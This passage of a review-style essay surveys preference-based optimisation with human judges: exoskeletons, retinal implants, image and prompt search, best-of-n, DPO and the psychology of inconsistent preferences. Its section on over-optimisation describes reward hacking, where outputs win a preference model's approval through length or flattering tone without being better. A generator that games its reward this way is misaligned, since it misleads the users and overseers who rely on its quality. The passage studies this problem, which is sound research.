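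In Schäfer and colleagues' trial, people used 16.6% less energy with their chosen assistance than when wearing the exoskeleton with zero torque. The researchers then shifted each timing by up to 8% of a stride in either direction. None of the shifts significantly affected energy use, and in all but two cases the saving was statistically equivalent to the original, within a margin of 5%. Yet different people's chosen timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride.

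Participants may have been choosing for comfort among settings that saved similar amounts of energy. Or they may have had only vague preferences and stopped at the first setting that felt good enough. Schäfer and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that people may like assistance that still works when the timing is slightly off. A blind comparison between the chosen timings and the shifted ones would help distinguish the two explanations. The University of Michigan (2022) quoted a researcher from the ankle study as saying that the next question was why people prefer what they prefer, and how those preferences affect their energy and muscles. These results suggest that energy explains at most a small part of people's timing preferences, at least near the settings they choose.

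The choice of baseline also affects how large the savings look. Liu and colleagues report in their summary that the optimised assistance reduced energy use by 14.5–15.4% compared with "unassisted walking", which meant wearing the 3.8-kilogram device switched off. Compared with not wearing the device, the saving was 8.6–13.0% on a treadmill and 4.5% outdoors. Someone deciding whether to use an exoskeleton would presumably care more about the second comparison. Only two or three people took part in these measurements, which show that the assistance helped but don't show that personalising it added to the benefit.

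Some mechanical measures do match people's preferences. Ramella and colleagues divided the average power with which the motors opposed the leg's movement by the average power with which they assisted it. For every participant, this ratio was lower on average in the profiles they chose than in those they rejected. In Liu and colleagues' trial, peak muscle activity, averaged over two people, was 19.0% higher with random profiles than with optimised ones at one walking speed and 22.8% higher at another. People seem to dislike assistance that opposes their movement, which rules out many inefficient settings, and to choose among the rest for other reasons.

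Those reasons vary from person to person. Energy use doesn't explain preferences in Atalante, since the machine does the walking, so Tucker and colleagues tested other formulas. One scored dynamic gaits higher, in which the body's weight moves ahead of its support, and another scored gaits higher if they keep the weight over the feet. The dynamic formula predicted all of one person's preferences but only 12.5% of a second person's, while the other formula predicted all of the second person's. The researchers say that the dynamic formula captures the preferences of five of the six people. That is generous, because it was right only 50% of the time for one of those five and 37.5% for another. Their conclusion that no single formula fits everyone is better supported.

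### Images for a retinal implant

A retinal implant uses electrodes to stimulate surviving cells in a blind person's eye, which makes the person see spots of light called phosphenes. The spots vary in size, shape and brightness between users. A neural network can work out which electrical pulses would produce a given picture, but it needs a description of the user's eye, which nobody can measure fully. The idea is to find that description by asking the user which of two images looks better.

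*Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants* (Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 17 sighted students, who looked at simulated implant images on a monitor. The researchers gave each student an imaginary eye whose 13 parameters the program had to estimate. In each of 60 comparisons, the student read a description such as "number eight" and chose which of two images matched it better. Another 39 comparisons tested the result against other ways of producing the images, with the left and right positions randomised.

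Sixteen of the 17 students preferred the optimised images. All 17 did when the researchers introduced errors into the model of the implant, and 14 did when the researchers used eyes unlike those in the network's training data. One of the alternatives was a crude method that converts the brightness of each part of the picture into the strength of a pulse, and it often produced unrecognisable images. A more informative alternative was the same network with average values for the 13 parameters. Students significantly preferred the optimised images to those too, so the personalisation apparently helped.

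However, the students' choices matched those of a simulated judge only about half the time, which is about what chance would give. The simulated judge tended to choose the image with the smaller pixel-by-pixel error. The students' answers did reduce that error, but only to 0.27, compared with 0.07 in earlier simulations. They may have cared more about whether the digit was legible than whether each pixel was right. If so, the search could work well for them but look inefficient when measured by pixel error. This is a good reason to be cautious about the many tests that use only simulated judges, since people who disagree with the formula may be judging by a different criterion rather than applying the same one less consistently.

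The students also had guidance in choosing between images. Because a monitor can't reproduce painfully bright light, the researchers displayed a brightness number next to each image and told the students that 2 was ideal, so they could reject an image by its number. The students saw both images together, without the fading that real implant users experience. A blind person would have to compare one sensation with the memory of another, as exoskeleton users do, so the trial leaves out one of the hardest parts of the real task.

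### An expert who couldn't write down the goal

The judge can be someone other than the person who will use the result. In *How to Capture Human Preference* (De Witte, Taets and colleagues, 2025), an expert tuned a robot arm that pushes a block to a target about 42 centimetres away. Four settings controlled how quickly the arm corrected different kinds of error. The researchers ran three preference-based methods three times each, and each search used 15 comparisons, or 30 pushes. The expert was satisfied with the results, though there was no blind test. In the paper's example, a badly tuned push took about 20 seconds and the best one took about six.

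The expert had also tried to write the goal as a formula that added up the time taken, the final distance from the target and the abruptness of the movements, with weights of 0.1, 1 and 1. After seeing which pushes the expert actually chose, the researchers changed the weights to 0.035, 7.5 and 11. This made accuracy about 21 times as important relative to time as it had been, and smoothness about 31 times. Even the revised formula often did not match the expert's choices.

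Part of the problem was that the formula left things out. It did not penalise late corrections, so one push scored well although it was slow and needed a large correction at the end. The researchers point out that apparent inconsistency may reflect a goal too complicated for the formula. They looked for a pattern in the disagreements over the course of the search, in case the expert's priorities had shifted, but found none clear enough to model. Some of the disagreements could also be noise, which repeating some comparisons would have helped to check.

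Physical trials add another source of noise. The program drew conclusions about settings from the expert's judgements of individual pushes. Someone put the block back by hand after each push, so its starting angle varied by about 1.4 degrees, and the same settings could produce a better push one time than the next. Even a perfectly consistent judge would therefore give inconsistent answers about the settings.

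De Witte and colleagues next fitted a Gaussian process to all the expert's comparisons and used its estimates in place of the formula. An ordinary optimiser then found settings that scored better than any from the original searches. This was almost guaranteed, because the optimiser was maximising the same score that the researchers used to compare the results. More usefully, the expert watched the new pushes on the real robot and broadly agreed with the model. If that holds up, an expert could answer questions once and let the program handle later tuning alone, at least until the expert's priorities changed.

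### How much control designers give up

An optimiser that proposes designs takes over some of a designer's work and control. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* had 11 professional designers test one way to divide the work. Each designer coloured two advertisements, one with 6 settings and one with 12, by making 50 comparisons for each. In one task, the program mostly proposed designs that a model predicted would attract enough clicks, and the designer considered only appearance. In the other, the program ignored clicks, so the designer had to consider both clicks and appearance.

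Nine of the 11 designers gave favourable answers about stress when the program handled clicks. One designer said that the other version often proposed terrible designs, which made the choices trivial, while with the click model she hesitated between two good ones. Those harder choices probably gave the program more information. The lower stress isn't surprising, because the designers had less to think about.

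Designers may find it easy to give up predicting clicks. In a preliminary study, the researchers found no positive correlation between what professional designers preferred and how often people clicked. As with walking assistance, then, asking people what they like can't replace measuring performance. However, the program's click rates were predictions, and the researchers assessed the system through questionnaires and interviews, without asking anyone to compare the finished advertisements blind.

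The designers were less willing to give up other choices. They wanted to adjust fonts and letter spacing, see more than two designs at once, and restrict the search when a client had already chosen the colours. Bontrager and colleagues' volunteers similarly asked to keep their best faces. A comparison doesn't let the designer say what she would change. Tucker and colleagues' request for longer steps is one remedy. De Witte and colleagues propose letting the operator decide during the search how exploratory the next candidates should be.

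For someone wearing an exoskeleton, control also means feeling that her movements are her own. Schäfer and colleagues measured this sense of agency with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.80 when the exoskeleton applied no torque and 0.49 with the assistance participants had chosen themselves, and it fell for all but one of them. The researchers had expected only a slight decrease. Choosing the settings evidently didn't stop people from feeling that the machine was moving them. However, the trial had no group with settings chosen by someone else, so it can't show whether choosing them helped at all.

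## Text and image generators

Someone using an image generator can describe what she wants in a prompt, but the prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified, and she may see that something is wrong without being able to say what. A program can use her judgements to find a better input for the generator, pick the best of several outputs, or retrain the generator.

### Steering past the prompt

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who wants a picture of the street where she grew up. She rewrites her prompt until rewriting stops helping, then chooses among pictures instead.

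MultiBO works with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. The noisy picture has about 16,000 dimensions, far too many to search with a person's answers, so MultiBO searches a smaller space. At each step the generator performs self-attention, a calculation in which every part of the picture takes information from the other parts. During the first fifth of the steps, MultiBO shifts, stretches, rotates and bends the numbers in that calculation, as if they were printed on a sheet of rubber. The set of all these distortions is the parameter space that MultiBO searches. Each round of the search has four stages.

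1. The program generates four versions of the picture with different distortions.
2. The user picks the one closest to what she has in mind, or several if they seem equally close.
3. The program fits a Gaussian process to her choices. If she picks one picture, it uses the Plackett–Luce formula for choosing a favourite from a set.
4. Expected improvement proposes one promising distortion. The program takes points on the line between the best distortion so far and the new one, then moves each point a little in the directions where estimated utility changes fastest. These become the next four versions.

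After 50 rounds, the user has seen 200 pictures. The paper also suggests picking several pictures when each gets a different part of the target right, but the program would then wrongly treat a choice made for one part as approval of the whole picture.

In tests of MultiBO, the person steering the search had an actual target picture, which is easier to keep in mind than a remembered childhood street. Thirty volunteers then compared the final pictures from eight methods and picked the two closest to the target. MultiBO had a win rate of 70.8%. The rate was 31.8% for the same search when a formula measuring visual distance from the target replaced the person's choices, and 15.6% for a rival method that also used a person's choices. The eight rates add up to 151%, so they can't simply be the share of times each method came first. The other five methods aimed at general appeal and had no information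 about the target, so beating them proves little. The paper doesn't report how many people did the steering.

The pictures that a person steered ended up closer to the target by the distance formula (0.550) than those the formula steered (0.592), which is hard to explain. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that people notice things that formulas don't capture. That could explain why volunteers preferred the person-steered pictures, but not why those pictures scored better on the measure that the other search was meant to reduce. The formula's choices may have led its search into a dead end, or the difference may be due to chance, as there were only three runs per target.

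Showing four pictures per round brought the search much closer to the target than showing two (a distance of 0.55, compared with 0.68). Six barely improved on four, and ten made the result worse, at 0.64. The researchers attribute this to people choosing less reliably from ten pictures, which seems plausible, but they didn't repeat any questions to check.

### Asking about one feature at a time

Rajagopalan and colleagues show their starting pictures next to the final ones but don't score them, so their study doesn't measure how much the search adds to prompting alone. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, did compare their method with ordinary prompting; it improves the prompt by asking questions with pictures as the answers.

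Suppose a user types "an app icon for hiking". A language model lists features that this leaves open, such as the main object or the colours, with several options for each. It also estimates how likely the user is to want each option. The system then asks about the feature with the highest value of

α × H,

where H is the expected information in the answer and α is how much the feature matters to the finished picture. If main objects and border styles each have four equally likely options, the two answers are equally informative, but if borders matter a tenth as much, the system asks about the main object first. It draws one picture per option from the same random starting noise, so that they differ mainly in the feature in question. The user clicks on one, the system adds her answer to a visible list of requirements, and a language model finally turns the list into a prompt.

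The formula treats a feature as settled after one answer, so it doesn't allow for noise. Users could correct the list by hand but rarely did.

In the study, 128 people designed something of their own, such as a logo or a dream interior, in up to 15 minutes. Half wrote and rewrote prompts, and half used the question system, answering about ten picture questions each. Afterwards they rated how well the process and the picture matched their intentions. On a scale from 4 to 28, the question group averaged 21.8, which was 19.8% higher than the prompting group's 18.2. The two groups reported similar workloads.

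These ratings came from the people who made the pictures. Some items asked whether the system had helped them clarify what they wanted, which gives an advantage to a system that asks questions. Nobody else compared the pictures blind, so the study is better evidence about the experience of making them than about the pictures themselves. Wen and colleagues also ran benchmark tests, but a language model played the user in those.

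One participant began with a 21-word description of a bedroom and ended with a 160-word prompt that included pop art against pastel walls. The researchers describe this as discovering preferences that the participant initially couldn't put into words. The system may instead have supplied the idea, which would fit the view that people construct preferences when asked for them. Repeating the exercise a week later with the same person and the same 21 words would help distinguish these explanations, because an existing preference should reappear.

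### Comparing prompts by their results

A prompt for a language model can also be a candidate, judged by the text the model produces from it. In *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) first have ChatGPT write a large pool of prompts, either from a few examples of the task or by rephrasing the user's own attempt. Another language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A neural network then learns to estimate latent utility from the embedding, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

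For each comparison, the program takes the prompt with the highest estimate. It pairs this with the prompt that has the highest value of

estimated utility + ν × uncertainty,

where the uncertainty is larger for prompts unlike the first one and unlike those already tried, and ν sets how adventurous the search is. The user sees one output from each prompt and says which is better.

The paper's title suggests human feedback, but all the feedback in its experiments was simulated. For 30 text tasks, a formula favoured prompts with higher accuracy on a set of test questions. For pictures, it favoured those most similar to a hidden target. In a third experiment, the feedback came from a preference model (usually called a reward model), a neural network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

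The method beat random search and two other ways of choosing pairs. On a task about naming the larger of two animals, it took 120 comparisons to raise accuracy from 30% to 100%. On a sentiment classification task, the best prompt was still useless after 60 comparisons. Lin and colleagues describe such numbers of comparisons as small, but few users would make 120 to improve a prompt.

The simulated user was also unusually noisy. Its scores ran only from 0 to 1, so under Bradley–Terry a prompt that is always right beats one that is always wrong 73% of the time. A real user would probably spot such a difference more reliably and need to make fewer comparisons. But a real user sees only one output per prompt, so a good prompt can lose because of one bad output.

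Later work also does not require human judges. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) uses a language model to judge the outputs, and *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) allows either a person or a simulator to be the labeller.

### Keeping the best of n

In best-of-n sampling, the generator produces n outputs, a judge or a preference model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Both the prompt and the generator stay unchanged. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes the method as perhaps the most widely used way of adapting a language model's answers to preferences without retraining the model.

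A person can easily choose one picture from four, but choosing one text from sixteen takes longer. Ou and colleagues' participants took about 20 seconds per summary, and at that rate reading sixteen would take more than five minutes for a single request. A preference model therefore usually makes the choice.

To measure how far selection changes a generator's behaviour, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the original probability of output y and q(y) is its probability after selection, the divergence is

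D = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)).

It is zero if selection changes nothing, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score no higher than a given one. For a single random output, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n outputs has u below t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then

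∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 the formula gives about 1.84 nats, and doubling n to 32 adds only 0.66. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues show that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. It is nearly exact if the generator rarely produces the same output twice. But if there are only two possible outputs, equally likely, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the program draws.

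Beirami and colleagues also prove that the output selected from n samples beats a single random one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. The same calculation applied to the best of several random exoskeleton profiles. However, these are wins according to the scorer, and if the scorer is a preference model, people may prefer the selected output much less often.

In Lin and colleagues' third experiment, the program generates a pool of answers and asks the user to compare selected pairs, a compromise between having a person read everything and having a model choose. In one example, about things to do in Atlantic City, the score rose from 82 to 180 over 20 rounds as the chosen answer went from a paragraph to a numbered list. Lin and colleagues say this change suits human preferences, but the score came from a preference model, which may simply score lists higher.

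### Training on recorded comparisons

Selecting among a generator's outputs has to be repeated for every request. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the generator's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it tends to produce preferred outputs without selection.

The derivation, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, set out, starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That goal is to maximise the average reward r minus β times the divergence from the original model. The larger β is, the closer the new model stays to the old one. The best possible model under this goal is already known to be

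π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the original model, x is the prompt, y is the answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. If a person preferred answer w to answer l, the loss for that comparison is

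L = −log σ( β log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the recorded comparisons. This is ordinary classification, in which the model learns to predict which answer won.

At the start, π equals π₀, so the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If β = 0.5 and training makes the preferred answer three times as likely as before and the rejected one a third as likely, the expression in brackets becomes 0.5 × log 9, or 1.10. The predicted probability then rises to 75%, and the loss falls to 0.29.

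*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an extension of the method to diffusion models. According to *SPROUT* (2026), the comparisons used to tune image generators can come from human annotators, learned preference models or hand-built scoring programs.

DPO uses the same model of choice as the live searches, but its basic form trains only on comparisons collected beforehand. These usually come from many people and cover many prompts, and they are used to train one generator for everybody. Nobody has to wait for the next pair, but the program can't get judgements of the unfamiliar outputs that its training makes more likely. Iterative versions partly make up for this by fitting a separate preference model to the recorded comparisons and using it to score new outputs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that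 separate preference models were more accurate on newly generated answers than the reward implied by DPO's own probabilities.

Recent reviews don't conclude that either DPO or reinforcement learning is better overall. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO needs less computation and trains more stably than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but may explore a narrower range of outputs. DPO also handles mislabelled comparisons less well, which the survey describes as the main obstacle to replacing PPO on large, noisy datasets. If so, inconsistent judges are a bigger problem for DPO than for PPO. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) also notes that direct methods do worse in some respects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an analysis that splits the gap between the methods into error from limits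 on what each model can represent and error from limited data. On that analysis, the better method may depend on the models and the amount of data.

### When the score rises and approval falls

A preference model only estimates what people like, so an optimiser that pushes the model's score high enough will start to find outputs the model overrates. The score then keeps rising while human approval stalls or falls, a problem called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

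Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a simulated judge, because enough human answers would have cost too much. A large "gold" preference model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller preference models learned from these labels. The researchers then optimised answers against the smaller models, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score was roughly

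d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the size of the preference model and how much data it had. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) The researchers chose the first formula from tests with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at 16 samples, choosing from about 4,200 would produce answers only as good as a single random one, even though the preference model would rate them far higher.

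The gold model's scores were consistent, so over-optimisation doesn't require inconsistent judges. Random errors in the scores make the winner look better than it is, but Gao and colleagues show that under simple assumptions they should slow the true score's rise, not reverse it. The decline suggests that preference models make systematic errors about unusual outputs. Larger preference models and more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the models predicted barely better than chance. One judge could never supply that many answers, which is one reason that searches for a single person use simpler models with few settings.

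Gao and colleagues showed that reward hacking doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, because they found it with best-of-n, which involves none. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the problem for methods that leave the weights unchanged. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a variant of best-of-n that provably avoids reward hacking, but acknowledges that the variant may be too cautious in practice.

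DPO has no separate preference model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in quality. They trained language models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the dataset. Allowing more divergence from the original model improved the summaries up to a point, then made them worse. Some models performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The decline was smaller in the largest models, and IPO, one of the two similar methods, was more resistant to it.

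The cause may be that the loss depends only on the answers in the recorded pairs. During training, both the preferred and the rejected answers often become less likely. Since probabilities must add up to 1, other answers become more likely, including ones nobody has compared. How well a model predicted the recorded choices also had almost no relation to how well it wrote summaries.

Length is the best-documented way for text to win approval without being better. People's recorded choices tend to favour longer answers, and DPO exaggerates this. Rafailov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that answers from DPO models kept getting longer during training after their win rate stopped improving. In Rafailov and colleagues' own tests, smaller models relied more heavily on length, and correcting for length didn't stop over-optimisation. A flattering or confident tone could also win approval if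 judges like it, but these experiments measured only length.

Most of this evidence relies on simulated judges, but *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with human ones. The researchers optimised image prompts against preference models, without reinforcement learning. In each of up to five rounds, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, an image generator made a picture from each, and the preference model picked the best. Two of the preference models, HPSv3 and Q-Align, predict general appeal. A third, which the researchers built from 70,000 ratings, predicts a particular person's taste. Six people then made 7,650 comparisons without knowing how any picture had been made.

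The scores below are Elo ratings, as used in chess. The last column uses the standard Elo formula to convert them into the chance of being preferred to the original picture.

| Prompt optimised for | Score | Chance of beating the original |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own predicted taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Another participant's predicted taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Nothing (the original picture) | 1016 | – |
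| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

Optimising the pictures for general appeal made them less appealing. The researchers describe the results as generic and oversaturated, with an "AI look". The study compares only the original and final pictures, so people may have liked some of the intermediate ones.

In a separate test on existing pictures, HPSv3 correctly predicted which of two had the higher average rating 67.7% of the time, almost the same as the personal model's 68.0%. Yet pictures got worse when optimised against HPSv3 and better when optimised against the personal model. As with the summaries, accuracy on existing examples is a poor guide to the results of optimisation. Maerten and colleagues suggest that older preference models learned from older generators' pictures and may steer newer generators towards the older ones' flaws.

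Personalisation produced a real but small gain. Using the judge's own predicted taste instead of another participant's raised the score by 27 points, which means winning about 54% of direct comparisons. The six judges had also supplied ratings used to train the model. For people it hadn't trained on, the model was right only 55% of the time on pairs where people disagreed.

A live search has some protection against over-optimisation, because the person sees each new batch and can reject pictures that the model overrates. In a study by Rajagopalan and colleagues, two automatic methods that maximised a model of aesthetic quality reached scores of about 7.7, compared with 6.7 for the pictures a person steered. But the researchers considered the automatic pictures very poor, and a different preference model gave them the lowest scores of any method. This protection only works against the model's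 mistakes. If the user tends to pick the more saturated picture or the longer answer, the search will produce more of those. She also has to keep judging carefully, which is hard after looking at 200 versions of the same street.

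## Why people's judgements change during a search

*The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou, Buschek and colleagues, 2022) reports that two professional 3D artists used a preference optimiser in their daily work for three months, and it seldom gave them what they wanted. The program simplified 3D models by reducing the number of small polygons that make up their surfaces. A computer can draw a model with fewer polygons more quickly, but removing too many spoils its shape. In each round, the program varied nine settings to make four simplified versions of a model. The artist scored each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or 0 if the geometry was faulty. The program turned the scores into comparisons, updated its estimate of the artist's preferences and proposed four new versions.

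The artists began 549 searches and ended 415 of them after the first four versions. Of the 134 searches that continued, only 16 (11.9%) ended with a satisfactory model. In a laboratory study, 20 people, most with no experience of 3D modelling, did ten searches each, and 97 of the 200 searches ended with a satisfactory model.

The 11.9% may make the program look worse than it was. If the artists ended many of the 415 searches because they already liked one of the first versions, the other 134 were the hard cases.

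In the laboratory, 79 searches lasted at least four rounds, and the average rating rose significantly in only four of them. This is weaker evidence against improvement than it seems, because searches that went well tended to end early, so few of them would be among the 79. Four rounds are too few for the usual test to detect a trend. If ratings had no trend, four averages would rise every time in one search out of 24 and fall every time in another, so even a steady rise isn't significant at the 5% level. People also often score versions relative to the others on the screen, so ratings can stay flat while the models improve.

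The artists' contradictions are more convincing. In one round, an artist gave two identical models of a head a 4 and a 1. He explained that he tended to give one version a terrible rating in every round, and that his ratings depended on what he had seen before. He also said he sometimes stopped giving higher scores because he had "decided on a different objective". The other artist gave a wheel with a faulty back a 5 because he had looked only at the front. Only the change of objective is drift in what the artist wanted. The terrible rating was a habit in using the scale, and the wheel's score was an oversight.

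### Blaming the judge or the optimiser

Ou and colleagues explain the failures mainly by known biases in human judgement. One is anchoring, in which earlier experience pulls later judgements towards it. Another is loss aversion, which may make an artist who has seen a fairly good model reluctant to give it up and harsher on new ones. One artist said it was frustrating to see flawed versions after a partly good one. The researchers also point out that the optimiser assumes a fixed preference, while the artists sometimes changed their goals.

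However, the optimiser may have been poor. The researchers argue that the trouble probably started with the people, because the program began every search with the same assumptions, but bad assumptions could have harmed every search. The artists' longer searches averaged about four rounds, which gave the program about 16 versions to learn the effects of nine settings from. Astudillo and colleagues' tests would have started with 36 random questions for that many settings. Some models may also have had no good simplified version for the program to find.

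The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't compare the optimiser with random proposals or test it on a simulated judge that never contradicts itself. If the optimiser had failed with that judge too, the artists' biases could hardly have been the main problem.

Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, tested whether experienced people get better results. Sixty people ranked four versions per round, with 20 people each working on text summaries, photos and 3D models. The quality of novices' results didn't differ significantly from that of the most experienced third, except that experienced people preserved the surfaces of 3D models slightly better. Yet experienced people were less satisfied, and those working on photos went through more rounds. The paper presents longer searches as a general effect of expertise,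 but the difference wasn't significant for text or 3D models.

The researchers suggest that experienced people notice flaws the program can't remove. That would explain why someone might keep searching without getting a better result. But each group had only six or seven people, so the study could easily have missed differences in quality, and nobody in the photo or 3D tasks claimed to be an expert. The satisfaction score also included a question about whether participants could make a better version themselves, and a skilled photo editor might say yes and still like the picture.

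### Getting tired and getting better at judging

There is limited direct evidence that fatigue makes people's answers inconsistent, although researchers often blame it. Ou and colleagues mention it as a possibility but don't test it. In their 2022 laboratory study, each person spent about 90 minutes on ten searches. They varied the order so that fatigue wouldn't always affect the same models, but they didn't report whether people's later searches went worse than their earlier ones.

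*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) found that people's choices became more consistent during a session. In the experiment, 84 students chose between unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned towards the students' pay. Each student made 45 choices, covering every pair of ten noises, and listened to the chosen noise each time. They then divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they preferred each. In one group, 35% of the first nine choices contradicted these final scores, compared with 21% of the last nine. If fatigue had been the main influence, the later choices should have contradicted the scores more often.

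Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers measured it. The last choices came just before the final scores, so even if someone's taste kept changing, their later choices would contradict those scores less often. Results from one group suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. These students made 20 difficult choices between similar noises before the 45 comparisons, and their contradictions showed no significant downward trend, as one would expect if they had already settled what they wanted. However, the total number of contradictions didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the evidence for learning is only suggestive.

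Some of the students had practised on 20 easy choices, in which one noise was clearly the worse deal. They were more confident in the later comparisons than students who had practised on difficult choices, but no more consistent. Similarly, someone who has only had to reject terrible photos may feel sure of her taste without having decided how much warmth she would give up for contrast.

People also seem to learn about their tastes by breeding designs. *Analysis of Changes Occurring to Interactive Evolutionary Computation Users* (Take, Onishi and colleagues, 2021) reports that most people who repeated the same interactive evolution task several times became more aware of what they preferred.

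Fatigue and learning require opposite corrections. If a judge's answers match her real preference 80% of the time when she is fresh and 60% when she is tired, her early answers should get log(0.8/0.2) / log(0.6/0.4), or about 3.4, times as much weight as her late ones. If she instead starts out unsure and learns as she goes, her late answers should get more weight. The usual models assume every answer is equally noisy, which is wrong in both cases.

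### The influence of position and wording

A candidate's position can affect whether people choose it. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings in a row. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described nonexistent differences between the stockings.

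Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds of four to one correspond to a utility gap of log 4, or about 1.4. If a program always put its newest photo on the right, an effect of the layout could be mistaken for an advantage of the photo. Showing each photo on a random side turns this bias into noise, which more answers can average out. Position probably matters less when candidates clearly differ, but as a search closes in on a good photo, many of the candidates it shows barely differ.

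Candidates can also affect one another's scores, as they did for the artist who rated one model terrible in every round. An artist who does this gives a decent model a 1 whenever the other three are better. Turning the scores into comparisons removes some of this error, since the order may still be right. It doesn't help with the two identical heads, because the program recorded a clear preference between them.

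The wording of the question also affects people's judgements. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this by changing only the question. One version steered people towards judging behaviour by its total reward, and another by its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best possible behaviour. When the wording matched the preference model that researchers then fitted to the answers, the fitted model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than with a neutral question. Someone choosing a photo might also pick a different one when asked "Which would you hang on your wall?" instead of "Which looks better?", so a search should use the same question throughout.

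### Preferences that people make up as they answer

These effects could be distortions of a preference that the judge already has. Some psychologists go further and argue that there is often no finished preference to distort. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, provided some of the early evidence. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

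- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of several pairs. About an hour later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If both answers came from the same latent utility, people would put a higher price on the bet they had chosen. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

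Carelessness can't explain the reversals, because they went mostly one way. Of the 173 students, 144 never made the opposite reversal, which was to choose a long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet. People also cared about the choices they reversed. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated their preference for the safe bet 3.10 on average when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they didn't.

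Fourteen other students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before each final decision. Lichtenstein and Slovic's proportions imply that these students still reversed 56% of their choices of the safe bet, but only 11% of their choices of the long shot. The researchers later reported similar reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

One explanation is that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To set a price, they start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so the size of the prize influences them less. A photo's owner who makes comparisons for ten rounds and then switches to ratings might therefore seem to have changed her mind when only the question has changed.

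Slovic, in *The construction of preference*, treats such reversals as part of the evidence that people construct preferences as they answer. How radical this claim is depends on what "construct" means. *Values and preferences* points out that all preferences are constructed if the word means only that context affects them. Hoeffler and Ariely take a middle position, in which people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. This view seems the most useful for designing a search, since it suggests that a search needs fewer precautions with a professional photographer than with someone editing her first photo.

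Choosing may also create a preference. In an experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 20 people made blind choices between pairs of faces that they liked equally. They then rated the chosen faces higher than before, while their ratings of the rejected faces didn't change significantly. Because the choices were blind, they couldn't have reflected a slight preference that the first ratings had missed.

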